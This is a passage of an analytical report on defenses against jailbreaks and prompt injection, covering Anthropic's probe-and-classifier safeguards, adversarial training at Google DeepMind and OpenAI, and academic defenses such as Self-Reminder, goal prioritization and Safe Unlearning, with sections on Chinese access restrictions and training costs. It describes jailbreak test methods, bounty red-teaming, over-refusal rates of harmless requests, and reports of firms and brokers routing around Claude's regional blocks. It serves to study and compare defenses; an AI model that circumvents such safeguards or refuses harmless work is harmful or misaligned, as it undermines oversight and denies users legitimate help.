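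By their estimate, such a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. On a fixed set of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe performed nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone.

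In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the fine-tuned classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Anthropic ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used 3.5% as much compute as the older classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it added roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. This roughly matches the 3.5% figure, since the older classifiers added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%.

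### How much the new system improved security

The table compares four designs from the 2026 paper. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the protected model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Refusals on production traffic |
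| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is clear, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If each discovery were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The final system's advantage over the cascade could easily be chance. The comparison also mixes different test questions and different versions of Claude.

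The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% reduction, but its rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The cascade refused slightly less than the final system. The probe's main contribution was to reduce the computation the safeguard needs.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but the cascade had passed the same kind of test. In the abstract of the paper's conference version, Cunningham and colleagues report that after more than 560,000 queries, no attack on the cascade had drawn out answers to all eight questions in comparable detail. Expert testers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for it, according to a footnote in the longer paper, although they needed substantial effort and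 automated tools. The failure of bounty participants to find a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't rule out success by a determined expert.

### Adversarial training at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

A classifier leaves the protected model as it was. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also change the model itself through adversarial training.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's own account of defending against an attack similar to jailbreaking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for a user. Here the user is the victim rather than the attacker, but the training works in much the same way. Google DeepMind continuously runs automated attacks against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini, and it used what it learned from Gemini 2.0 to fine-tune Gemini 2.5.

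The team also tested other defenses, including training-free ones such as paraphrasing text or asking the model to check itself. Many defenses that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to the attacks. Testing a defense, trained or not, only against attacks that existed before it can therefore make it look stronger than it is.

Shi and colleagues found that a developer who makes a concerted effort can use adversarial training without making a model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, a problem earlier academic work had reported. They also concluded that adversarial training is not enough on its own, because nobody can list every possible attack, and that developers need protection at every layer of a system. Improving a model's general abilities is no substitute for these defenses, since models that follow instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

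OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers on a larger scale. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes an attacking model called GPT-Red. OpenAI uses such attackers to generate both training material and tests. To check that Astra had not simply memorized its training attacks, the company took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker kept out of training. Astra still refused at high rates. On tests of instructions hidden in outside content, the kind of attack that Google DeepMind studied, OpenAI's models improved from resisting 96.23% of attacks to resisting 99.79%.

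A persistent attacker can still get past a model with a high average score. A model that resists each attempt 99% of the time would withstand 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses a stricter test, in which an attacker can adjust its approach over several turns and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra improved on safety while making fewer unnecessary refusals, which supports Google DeepMind's view that the two goals need not conflict.

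Outside experts are more reserved about adversarial training. In May 2026, Singapore brought together an international group to agree on priorities for safety research. The group's report, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, called adversarial training against diverse attacks a standard but flawed defense. It found that human experts and automated attacks could consistently get around the safeguards of leading systems, although developers had made this much harder. The contributors included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as researchers at Tsinghua and Fudan universities, so Chinese academics and Western companies do not differ much on this point.

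### What the companies deployed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now use trained safeguards in several layers. In addition to the classifiers and monitoring around Astra, OpenAI applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it considers risky and retests each new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. OpenAI measured Astra's jailbreak resistance without these outer layers, so the published rates describe the model alone, not the deployed product.

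Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers to decide what it can sell to whom. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the two models' system card, Fable is the same model as Mythos with classifiers added. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists the subjects that the classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 covered: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Guarding against distillation protects Anthropic's business at least as much as it protects the public.

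The Fable 5 system card describes the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. The safeguards' classifiers let Anthropic adjust its rules between releases. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but relaxed them to allow some searches for software vulnerabilities.

### What a university could reproduce

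The most obvious advantage these companies have over universities is computing power. It clearly helps, since Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers improved with larger models, more training examples and more varied ones. But many university groups can fine-tune a small classifier, and Anthropic's work also required several things that computing power can't replace.

| Input | What Anthropic used | Could a university obtain it? |
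| --- | --- | --- |
| Written rules | Lists of harmful and harmless categories | Yes. Anthropic published an example |
| A model that answers harmful questions | A version of Claude without safety training | Partly, by adapting an open-weight model |
| Paid testers | About 183 active testers for the prototype and 339 participants in the public demo, with about $150,000 in payments | On a smaller scale |
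| Test queries | About 1.7 million across the four designs in the 2026 paper | Mostly from public collections of old attacks |
| Live traffic | 5,000 conversations in 2025, and later a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rarely, except through a company |
| Access to the protected model's internals | Claude's hidden states | Only for open-weight models |
| A product to protect | Claude and its users | Usually not |

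Recruiting testers depends partly on money. A large research grant could cover $150,000, but few groups would spend that much on attacking a single defense. Anthropic later raised its top reward to $35,000. It can also offer testers access that a university can't. Participants in the program described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* got early access to an unreleased safeguard on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Government institutes and specialist groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, have also attacked versions of the classifiers.

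Live traffic is harder to replace. Universities can use WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that Anthropic itself used to set its classifiers' thresholds, but public logs contain requests that people made to another product at another time. Small test sets can't measure refusal rates as low as the ones Anthropic reports. At a rate of 0.05%, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts would produce on average about one refusal in every eight runs, so academics could not use it to tell Anthropic's final system from one that refused twice as often.

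University groups would also have less reason to reduce refusals of harmless requests, because they can publish a defense that works in principle and leave that work to others. A company whose model refuses one harmless request in a thousand may annoy many customers every day, so it has a reason to spend months halving that rate.

Access to a model's internals depends more on who owns the model than on effort or money, so university researchers who build defenses from hidden states use open-weight models.

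## Self-Reminder and the closed-model explanation

Researchers without a model's weights can't fine-tune the model or read its hidden states, but they can still change its input text. This may be the simplest explanation of why university researchers write training-free defenses. It seems to fit China especially well, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially offers its models there. Self-Reminder, which adds a few sentences to each request sent to ChatGPT, looks like a clear example.

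### How Self-Reminder works

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that places the user's request between two fixed pieces of text. The first begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!", followed by an instruction to answer the query responsibly. The second repeats the reminder. Neither mentions a particular danger, so an operator can use the same text for every request.

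The name comes from psychology, where a self-reminder is a cue that helps people do what they intended. Developers train models to follow instructions, and jailbreaks exploit that training. The reminder tries to use the same training to defend the model, and this reasoning doesn't depend on the analogy. Using the opening and closing texts together protected ChatGPT best, followed by the opening text alone and then the closing text alone.

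The researchers tested the defense with jailbreak prompts from a public website. They collected 76, dropped two that needed manual adjustment, and kept the 58 that worked on ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. They combined each of these with ten harmful requests, half for misinformation and half for material such as phishing emails, and ran the resulting 580 test cases five times on each model. Two automatic methods scored the answers, and people checked the roughly one in ten on which the methods disagreed, according to Xie, Yi and colleagues in *Supplementary Information for "Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder"*.

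| Model | Weights | Attack success without the reminder | Attack success with it | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Closed | 67.21% | 19.34% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 20.00% | 4.65% | 77% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Open | 14.17% | 4.97% | 65% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | Open | 86.69% | 69.62% | 20% |

The 67.21% figure overstates how easy ChatGPT was to jailbreak, because the researchers had removed the prompts that rarely worked. The drop is still informative because both figures come from the same prompts. With the reminder in place, misinformation requests got through about 24% of the time on ChatGPT, compared with 14% for the other requests.

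Vicuna benefited least from the reminder. Its developers had fine-tuned it from an early Llama model without emphasizing safety, and Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder helps only if a model has already learned the relevant values.

The team also wrote two attacks aimed at the reminder, and neither defeated it. This is a milder test than Google DeepMind's continuous automated attacks. In a separate experiment on private email addresses, a multi-step jailbreak still worked about 80% of the time with the reminder, down from about 90% without it.

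### Side effects

On most standard language tasks, ChatGPT did about as well with the reminder as without it. Its score for recognizing paraphrases rose from 79.9 to 82.6. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72.9% to 69.0%, possibly because the more cautious model chose "neutral" too often.

Users would mainly have noticed longer answers. When Xie and colleagues asked how to buy a gun in California, which is legal, the protected model still explained the process after a paragraph about responsible behavior. They presented such borderline questions as examples and did not report an over-refusal rate for them.

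### Later tests

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested 11 defenses on open-weight models and found much larger side effects. With Self-Reminder, Llama 3.1 refused 11.7% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, up from 4.8%. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 48% on school mathematics problems and from 31% to 9% on multiple-choice law questions. The law questions usually have ten options, so 9% is about what guessing would achieve. The model may often have failed to give an answer in a form that the scoring program could recognize. Qwen2 did better, losing five percentage points in school mathematics and refusing fewer harmless questions than it did without Self-Reminder.

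Self-Reminder also gave disappointing safety results when Zhang and colleagues asked five models plainly unsafe questions, without any jailbreak. Three models answered more of these questions with the reminder than without it, though the increases were only two to four percentage points and could be chance. Llama 3.1 answered fewer, dropping from 7.5% to 3.0%, and Mistral barely changed. A reminder might help more against disguised requests, which this experiment did not include.

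*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, November 2026) did use jailbreaks. The two researchers, who work at universities in Bangladesh, compared a reminder with a keyword blacklist, paraphrasing and a filter for odd-looking text. The reminder worked best overall. It reduced successful jailbreaks from 10 out of 20 to 2 on Mistral-7B, and from 9 out of 20 to 1 on Llama 3.1. Paraphrasing did equally well on Llama 3.1 but didn't help on Mistral, and the filter stopped none of the jailbreaks.

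With so few prompts, 2 successes out of 20 could reflect a true rate from about 1% to 32%. The scoring was also unreliable, because a program counted an answer as a success unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals, and it missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes. A reminder could therefore seem to improve safety just by changing how a model words its refusals. Niloy and Rahaman did not measure over-refusal with the reminder. Their version also differed from the original in that it came only before the request and told the model to refuse harmful requests even when they were disguised as role-play or written in code.

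Both comparisons date from 2026, but they tested reminders on models from 2024 or earlier. No published test of Self-Reminder seems to cover a leading model of 2026. It would probably help such a model less, because developers now train their models much more thoroughly to resist jailbreaks. Mia and colleagues, whose experiments included the newer Qwen3.5-4B, argue that researchers should judge a defense by what it adds to a model's existing safety. If a reminder stops 70% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise succeed, it lowers attack success by 47 percentage points on a model that fails 67% of the time, but by only 1.4 points on a model that fails 2% of the time.

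### Access to closed models from China

The team behind Self-Reminder had unusually good access to closed models. Its joint first authors worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. The others worked at the same Hong Kong university, Tsinghua University, Sony AI and Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where the corresponding author was based. The team used ChatGPT through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and GPT-4 through OpenAI's own API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model.

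OpenAI had never officially supported mainland China or Hong Kong. Lu writes in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that mainland developers could still often call its API directly, though the connection sometimes failed. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that OpenAI would block such traffic more strictly from July 9, 2024. The block depends on where requests come from, so it affects a university lab as much as a startup.

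Azure remained an alternative. According to OODA Loop, Microsoft said its service for eligible Chinese customers had not changed, and Lu found that customers could apply with a company's details or a work email address. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* notes that Azure also served Hong Kong. Feng reports in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* that some months later Microsoft closed individual subscriptions on the mainland and kept only enterprise customers. A student with a personal subscription would have lost access, but it is unclear whether Microsoft treats universities as enterprises.

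Anthropic already barred use from China, including by universities there, before it tightened its rules in September 2025. Its terms allow use only in line with its policy on supported regions. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to organizations abroad that are under Chinese control, including any majority-owned by Chinese companies. The change mainly affected overseas subsidiaries. An overseas campus of a Chinese university might be harder to classify, and the announcement does not mention universities.

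In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked a much larger group. According to Chow (2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*), the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available globally again on July 1.

Companies and individuals in China have continued to gain access to Claude despite Anthropic's restrictions. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to do so. *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (IANS, 2026) described brokers who resell access to users in China.

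Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026. The new version of its policy, which took effect on November 12, bases eligibility on a user's location and a company's ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). A Chinese student at a university in a supported country should qualify. But some users who verified their identity with a Chinese passport lost their accounts, while others kept them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned, starting November 20, to screen outside services that offer direct access to its models.

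| Measure | Whom it covers | Effect on a mainland university |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's API block, July 2024 | Anyone sending requests from an unsupported place, including Hong Kong | Loses direct access, but may be able to use Azure |
| Microsoft's change to Azure, some months later | Individual subscribers on the mainland | Needs to qualify as an enterprise customer |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | Organizations anywhere under control from an unsupported region | Little change, because its location already ruled it out |
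| US order, June 2026 | Foreign users of Anthropic's newest models | Little change, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's updated policy, November 2026 | People and businesses in unsupported regions, and companies abroad controlled from them | Still ineligible, with identity checks making workarounds harder |
| OpenAI's screening, November 2026 | Outside services that give direct access to its models | Probably fewer indirect routes |

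These restrictions support the closed-model explanation less than they first appear to. OpenAI withholds GPT-4's weights from everyone, so neither a laboratory in Pennsylvania nor one in Hefei can read the model's hidden states. That could explain why academics in general write prompt-level defenses for ChatGPT, but not why Chinese academics would write more of them. Blocking the service makes even prompt-level experiments on ChatGPT impossible, so a laboratory that loses access has to work on open-weight models, which it can fine-tune.

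### Which models Chinese papers protect

The 13 mainland defenses in the earlier tally give an idea of what Chinese researchers work on. Most of the entries below, like the lead institutions, come from background knowledge of the papers, and the lists of models may be incomplete. All the Llama, Vicuna, Qwen, Mistral and Alpaca models are open-weight.

| Defense | Type | Models protected in its tests | Could it protect a model available only as a chat service? |
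| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDDF | Strictly training-free | Unclear | Yes |
| Goal Prioritization | Strictly training-free | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama 2, Vicuna | Yes |
| ICD | Strictly training-free | Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | Yes |
| RAIN | Strictly training-free | LLaMA, Llama 2, Vicuna | No |
| AVGAN | Loosely training-free | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral | No |
| DRO | Loosely training-free | Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and others | No |
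| JBShield | Loosely training-free | Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral | No |
| PAT | Loosely training-free | Llama 2, Vicuna, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Yes, after tuning on an open-weight model |
| Aligner | Trained | GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2, Vicuna and others | Yes |
| DELMAN | Trained | Llama 2, Vicuna | No |
| IBProtector | Trained | Llama 2, Vicuna, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others | Yes |
| Safe RLHF | Trained | Alpaca | No |
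| Safe Unlearning | Trained | Vicuna, Mistral | No |

All 12 defenses whose test models are known protected at least one open-weight model, and eight protected only open-weight models. ICD puts examples of refusals into the prompt, but every model in its row could have been fine-tuned, so a lack of access to weights does not explain the choice to work on the prompt.

The closed-model explanation can't account for half of the eight training-free defenses, because they require more access than a ChatGPT customer has. RAIN needs control over how the model generates its answer, AVGAN and JBShield need hidden states, and DRO's tuned prompt consists of vectors, not text. Researchers can use open-weight models as convenient stand-ins for closed ones, and PAT did something like this when it tuned a piece of text on open-weight models and then used it with GPT-4. But those four defenses couldn't be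 moved to a closed chat service in this way.

Researchers can still train a defense for a closed model. Aligner, from Peking University, is a separate model that learns to correct other models' answers, so it can improve GPT-4's answers without access to GPT-4's weights. Two of the five trained defenses in the table could protect a closed model, compared with four of the eight training-free ones. The difference would probably be much larger if closed models were the main reason for avoiding training.

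Researchers elsewhere also work on open-weight models. Niloy and Rahaman used seven of them, and Mia and colleagues in Florida used Qwen and Llama models. Zhang and colleagues chose publicly available models to make their experiments easier to reproduce, which would be a good reason in any country. They also used OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini, but only to classify the answers. Co-authors at Columbia University and the University of California, Riverside, may have provided access to it.

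Chinese researchers also have strong domestic models to choose from. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) discusses several open-weight ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. A university may lack the computing power to run the largest of these, but it still has access to their weights.

### Before and after OpenAI's block

If losing ChatGPT pushed Chinese researchers toward open-weight models, prompt-level defenses should have become less common after July 2024. The tally shows a change in this direction. Nine of the 13 defenses appeared before OpenAI's block, and five of those nine act on the prompt: DRO, Goal Prioritization, IBProtector, ICD and PAT. Of the four later defenses, only EDDF does. AVGAN and JBShield use hidden states, and DELMAN edits weights.

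Four papers are too few to establish a trend. Four of the 13 defenses picked at random would include at most one prompt-level defense about a third of the time. Interest in hidden states was also growing outside China during this period, and many Chinese users kept some form of access after the block. Even if the decline is real, it suggests that restrictions on access discourage prompt-level work, which is the opposite of what the closed-model explanation requires.

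### How much closed models explain

The explanation works best for people who want to protect a particular closed product. A business that builds a customer-service assistant on ChatGPT can add a reminder in an afternoon, but it can't fine-tune ChatGPT's weights on its own computers. Researchers may find prompt-level defenses attractive because so many businesses could use them. But that reason applies equally in the United States and China, and it explains only some of the training-free defenses from either country.

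Even for Self-Reminder, access to the model was only one consideration, and perhaps not the main one. Xie and colleagues say they wanted a simple defense that avoided the labor and computing that fine-tuning requires. They present its ability to work without that access as an additional advantage.

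## Two Tsinghua defenses and the computing-power explanation

Fine-tuning a model takes computing power, and researchers who have too little of it may write a prompt instead. American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, so a shortage of computing power could matter more there than elsewhere. Xu and colleagues write in their Shanghai survey that fine-tuning defenses require "substantial compute" for each model, but they don't say how much.

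Two defenses from a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing can be used to estimate the amount of computing power involved. Goal prioritization has a prompt version and a fine-tuned version, while Safe Unlearning always requires training. The two papers have the same joint first authors, so the country and institution are the same for both, and much of the equipment probably is too.

### Goal prioritization as a prompt

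Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, trace jailbreaks to the competing objectives described earlier, and argue that training does not teach models whether safety or helpfulness comes first. They think a reminder to be responsible stresses safety but does not specify whether it takes priority over helpfulness. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues at Fudan who tested Self-Reminder.)

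The prompt version states the ranking in text placed before the user's request. It tells the model to refuse if an answer could be harmful and otherwise to help as fully as it can. It then gives two worked examples: a harmless question about getting good grades, which is answered in full, and a harmful request, which is refused. Before answering, the model must write a short analysis of whether the request conflicts with the rule. The operator can hide this analysis from the user.

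The researchers combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions into 1,000 test cases. They chose questions that models had often answered in earlier research, so the jailbreak success rates without a defense are high. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

| Model | Attack success, no added defense | With Self-Reminder | With goal prioritization | Over-refusal, no added defense | With goal prioritization |
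| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% | 17.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 17.2% | 24.0% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% | 42.8% | 35.6% |
| Vicuna, 33 billion parameters | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% | 9.6% | 23.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion parameters | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 36.4% | 52.8% |

A small trained classifier that was about 96% accurate judged the answers, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the larger ones are convincing. Removing the worked examples raised the attack success rate against ChatGPT from 3.6% to 10.8%, and removing the written analysis raised it to 10.5%. Four prompts written to defeat the defense raised the rate to 7.8%.

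The prompt worked best on models that follow instructions well. The smallest Vicuna model still gave harmful help on about a third of jailbreak attempts, and its answers to harmless questions got worse. On one set of 80 such questions, GPT-4 preferred its answers to an older OpenAI model's 50% of the time, down from 72.5% without the prompt.

### Goal prioritization in training

Zhang and colleagues offer the prompt for cases where training is "inaccessible or cost-prohibitive". For other cases, they fine-tune the model so that it needs only a short instruction.

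The training data contains 10,000 harmless questions and 500 harmful requests disguised with jailbreak prompts. Each harmful request appears twice, once with an instruction to put safety first, where the model is trained to refuse, and once with an instruction to put helpfulness first, where it is trained to give a harmful answer. If every example put safety first, the model could learn to ignore the instruction. The harmless questions get a helpful answer under either instruction. ChatGPT wrote a short analysis for each example, which the model also learns to produce.

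The researchers tried this on the base version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which Meta had not trained to refuse. When the model was fine-tuned on harmless questions alone, its attack success rate was 71.0%. Adding ordinary refusals of jailbreaks lowered the rate to 20.3%, and goal prioritization lowered it to 6.6%. Leaving the harmful answers out of the goal prioritization training raised the rate only to 8.0%. A developer might prefer that version, because the full one teaches the model to help with harmful requests whenever an instruction puts helpfulness first.

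The prompt alone had achieved 2.5% on the chat version of the same model, but Meta had already trained that version to refuse, and the prompt could build on that training. This doesn't mean that training the defense is the worse choice. Zhang and colleagues recommend the trained defense where possible, since it hardly affected the quality of ordinary answers.

### Safe Unlearning

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, start from the observation that jailbreaks of the same question can look very different but lead to similar answers. In the detective novel example, a user could disguise the question in many ways, but every successful jailbreak produces the murderer's name. A model that has become very unlikely to produce the name is hard to jailbreak, whatever the disguise.

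The training set contains only 100 harmful questions, none of them disguised. Each has a harmful answer, written by an open model without safety training, and a refusal written by GPT-4o. The researchers checked the answers by hand and added 1,000 ordinary conversations. Training minimizes

L = α · L_h + γ · L_r + L_g

where α and γ are weights that set the balance. L_h makes the harmful answer less likely. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to this answer, divided by the probability it gave before training. The penalty can be written as

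L_h = log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant that controls how strongly the penalty responds to changes in r. At the start r is 1, so the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.01 once the answer is a hundred times less likely. The pressure therefore fades as the answer disappears. A simpler method that kept pushing the probability down without limit could damage the rest of the model.

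L_r is the usual next-token penalty for failing to produce the refusal. When the researchers removed it, the models answered harmful questions with repetitive nonsense. L_g applies the same penalty to the ordinary conversations, which preserves the model's general abilities. Without it, Llama 3.1's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.78 to 3.23 out of 10.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Except in the last row, the test used 100 harmful questions that were not in the training set.

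| Test | No added defense | Ordinary refusal training | Safe Unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful questions | 25.0% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Ten handwritten jailbreaks | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreaks optimized with the model's gradients | 73.0% | 68.0% | 4.0% |
| Jailbreaks refined by another language model | 80.0% | 69.0% | 15.0% |
| Harmless questions refused | 4.0% | 4.4% | 29.6% |

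The model became safer on questions it had not been trained on, which the researchers call a "ripple effect". They found that its hidden states for different harmful answers lie close together and that these answers share phrases and steps, so making some of them unlikely affects the others. The effect is weaker for requests with no standard answer. For example, a person can write a misleading political article in many ways, so there is no single set of facts to remove.

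Two details make the results less impressive. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also fine-tuned the undefended model on the ordinary conversations. This can weaken a model's refusals, so Llama 3.1 as Meta released it may be safer than the first column suggests. Safe Unlearning also made the model refuse nearly a third of the harmless but alarmingly worded questions, although on another model, Mistral, refusals rose only from 2.8% to 7.2%.

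### The cost of one training run

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training, counting repeats. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to work out how the weights should change.

Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes

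6 × 7,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 4.2 × 10^17 operations

Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, can do about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second at its peak. At half that speed, the run would take about 45 minutes.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. That is $1.86 per chip-hour, so the 45-minute run would cost about $1.40.

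Real runs are slower than this. The Tsinghua papers report their hardware and training times, and their training examples had a maximum length, so one can calculate an upper limit on the computation each run needed.

| | Goal prioritization, trained version | Safe Unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | 13 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Most tokens the training could include | 45 million | 7.4 million |
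| Estimated time at half of peak speed | 6.3 chip-hours | 0.6 chip-hours |
| Reported time | 16 hours on 4 A100s (64 chip-hours) | 2 hours on 3 A100s (6 chip-hours) |
| Cost at $1.86 per chip-hour | About $119 | About $11 |

Both runs took around ten times as long as estimated. Khandelwal and colleagues found a similar gap in their tests, where runs without special optimization took six times the duration calculated from peak speed.

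Memory is one likely reason. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights with the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 208 gigabytes for 13 billion parameters. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes, so several chips have to share the model and keep exchanging data.

Even at ten times the estimate, the example run would cost less than $15. A research project needs many runs, but they would still cost relatively little. Zhang and colleagues did more than 100 experimental runs for the Safe Unlearning paper. If each had been a separate training run of six chip-hours, the total would have been around $1,100.

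The goal prioritization prompt is roughly 650 tokens long, and the model has to read it with every request. Unless the result of that reading can be stored between requests, reading the prompt 200,000 times takes a 13-billion-parameter model as many operations as the whole fine-tuning run. The prompt is therefore cheaper for a researcher with 1,000 test cases, but only by about $100.

### Why adversarial training costs more

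The calculation changes if the model has to train against attacks made for it along the way. Suppose that each attack takes k steps and that each step needs about as much computation as a normal training pass. The total is then

C ≈ (k + 1) × 6 × N × D

With ten steps, the 45-minute run becomes one of about 8 hours.

The number of steps, and the computation each one takes, depend on what the attack changes. A program can shift hidden states slightly in whichever direction weakens the model's refusal, and a few such shifts may be enough. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so a program that searches for a harmful wording has to try many replacements and run the model on them to see which works best.

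*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) compares the two approaches. R2D2, a method that searches over words, used about 128.5 times as much computation to produce one training example as attacks on the model's internal vectors did, and 299 times as much for the whole training. If the 299-fold ratio applied to the 8-hour run, that run would take about 100 days on one A100 or 13 days on eight, and would cost around $4,600.

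Nearly all of that computation goes into finding attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that changing the weights took less than 3% of the computation in its own R2D2 runs. The researchers ran between four and seven rounds of training, depending on how much computing power they had. Limited computing power clearly matters for this kind of work, even with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

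### Cheaper methods from two other Chinese universities

Researchers can avoid most of this cost by choosing the attack carefully. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, describe a defense called LATPC from East China Normal University in Shanghai. It replaces the search for an attack with a subtraction:

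H′ = H − λ · (M ⊙ D)

H is the model's hidden state for a harmful request. D is the simple steering direction described earlier (the harmful average minus the harmless one), so subtracting it makes refusal less likely. M keeps the 30% of entries in D that vary least across examples and sets the rest to zero, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and λ sets the strength. The result, H′, imitates a successful jailbreak, and the researchers then train the model to refuse anyway.

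They also save memory with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. With LATPC's settings, the researchers train about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. In Llama 3, they added these matrices to only four layers.

The training set has about 10,000 examples. Yi and colleagues do not report their hardware. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them would take about 26 minutes on an A100 by the formula, or a little over four hours at the Tsinghua group's actual speeds.

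Yi and colleagues tested LATPC on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with five kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate fell from 37% to 6%. On a different set of harmful questions, though, the strongest jailbreak still worked 63% of the time, down from 76%. Refusals of harmless but alarming questions rose from 10.0% to 26.2%, even though LATPC includes a separate step to reduce them. (Another table in the paper gives 36.2% for what seems to be the same setup.)

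*JPU*, the 2026 unlearning paper mentioned earlier, comes from China's National University of Defense Technology. The method starts with a stock of 200 ready-made jailbreak prompts and repeats three steps:

1. It tries some of the prompts on the current model, keeps those that the model doesn't reliably refuse, and makes random variations of them.
2. It estimates which connections inside the model contribute most to a harmful answer and least to ordinary ones, and selects the top 5%.
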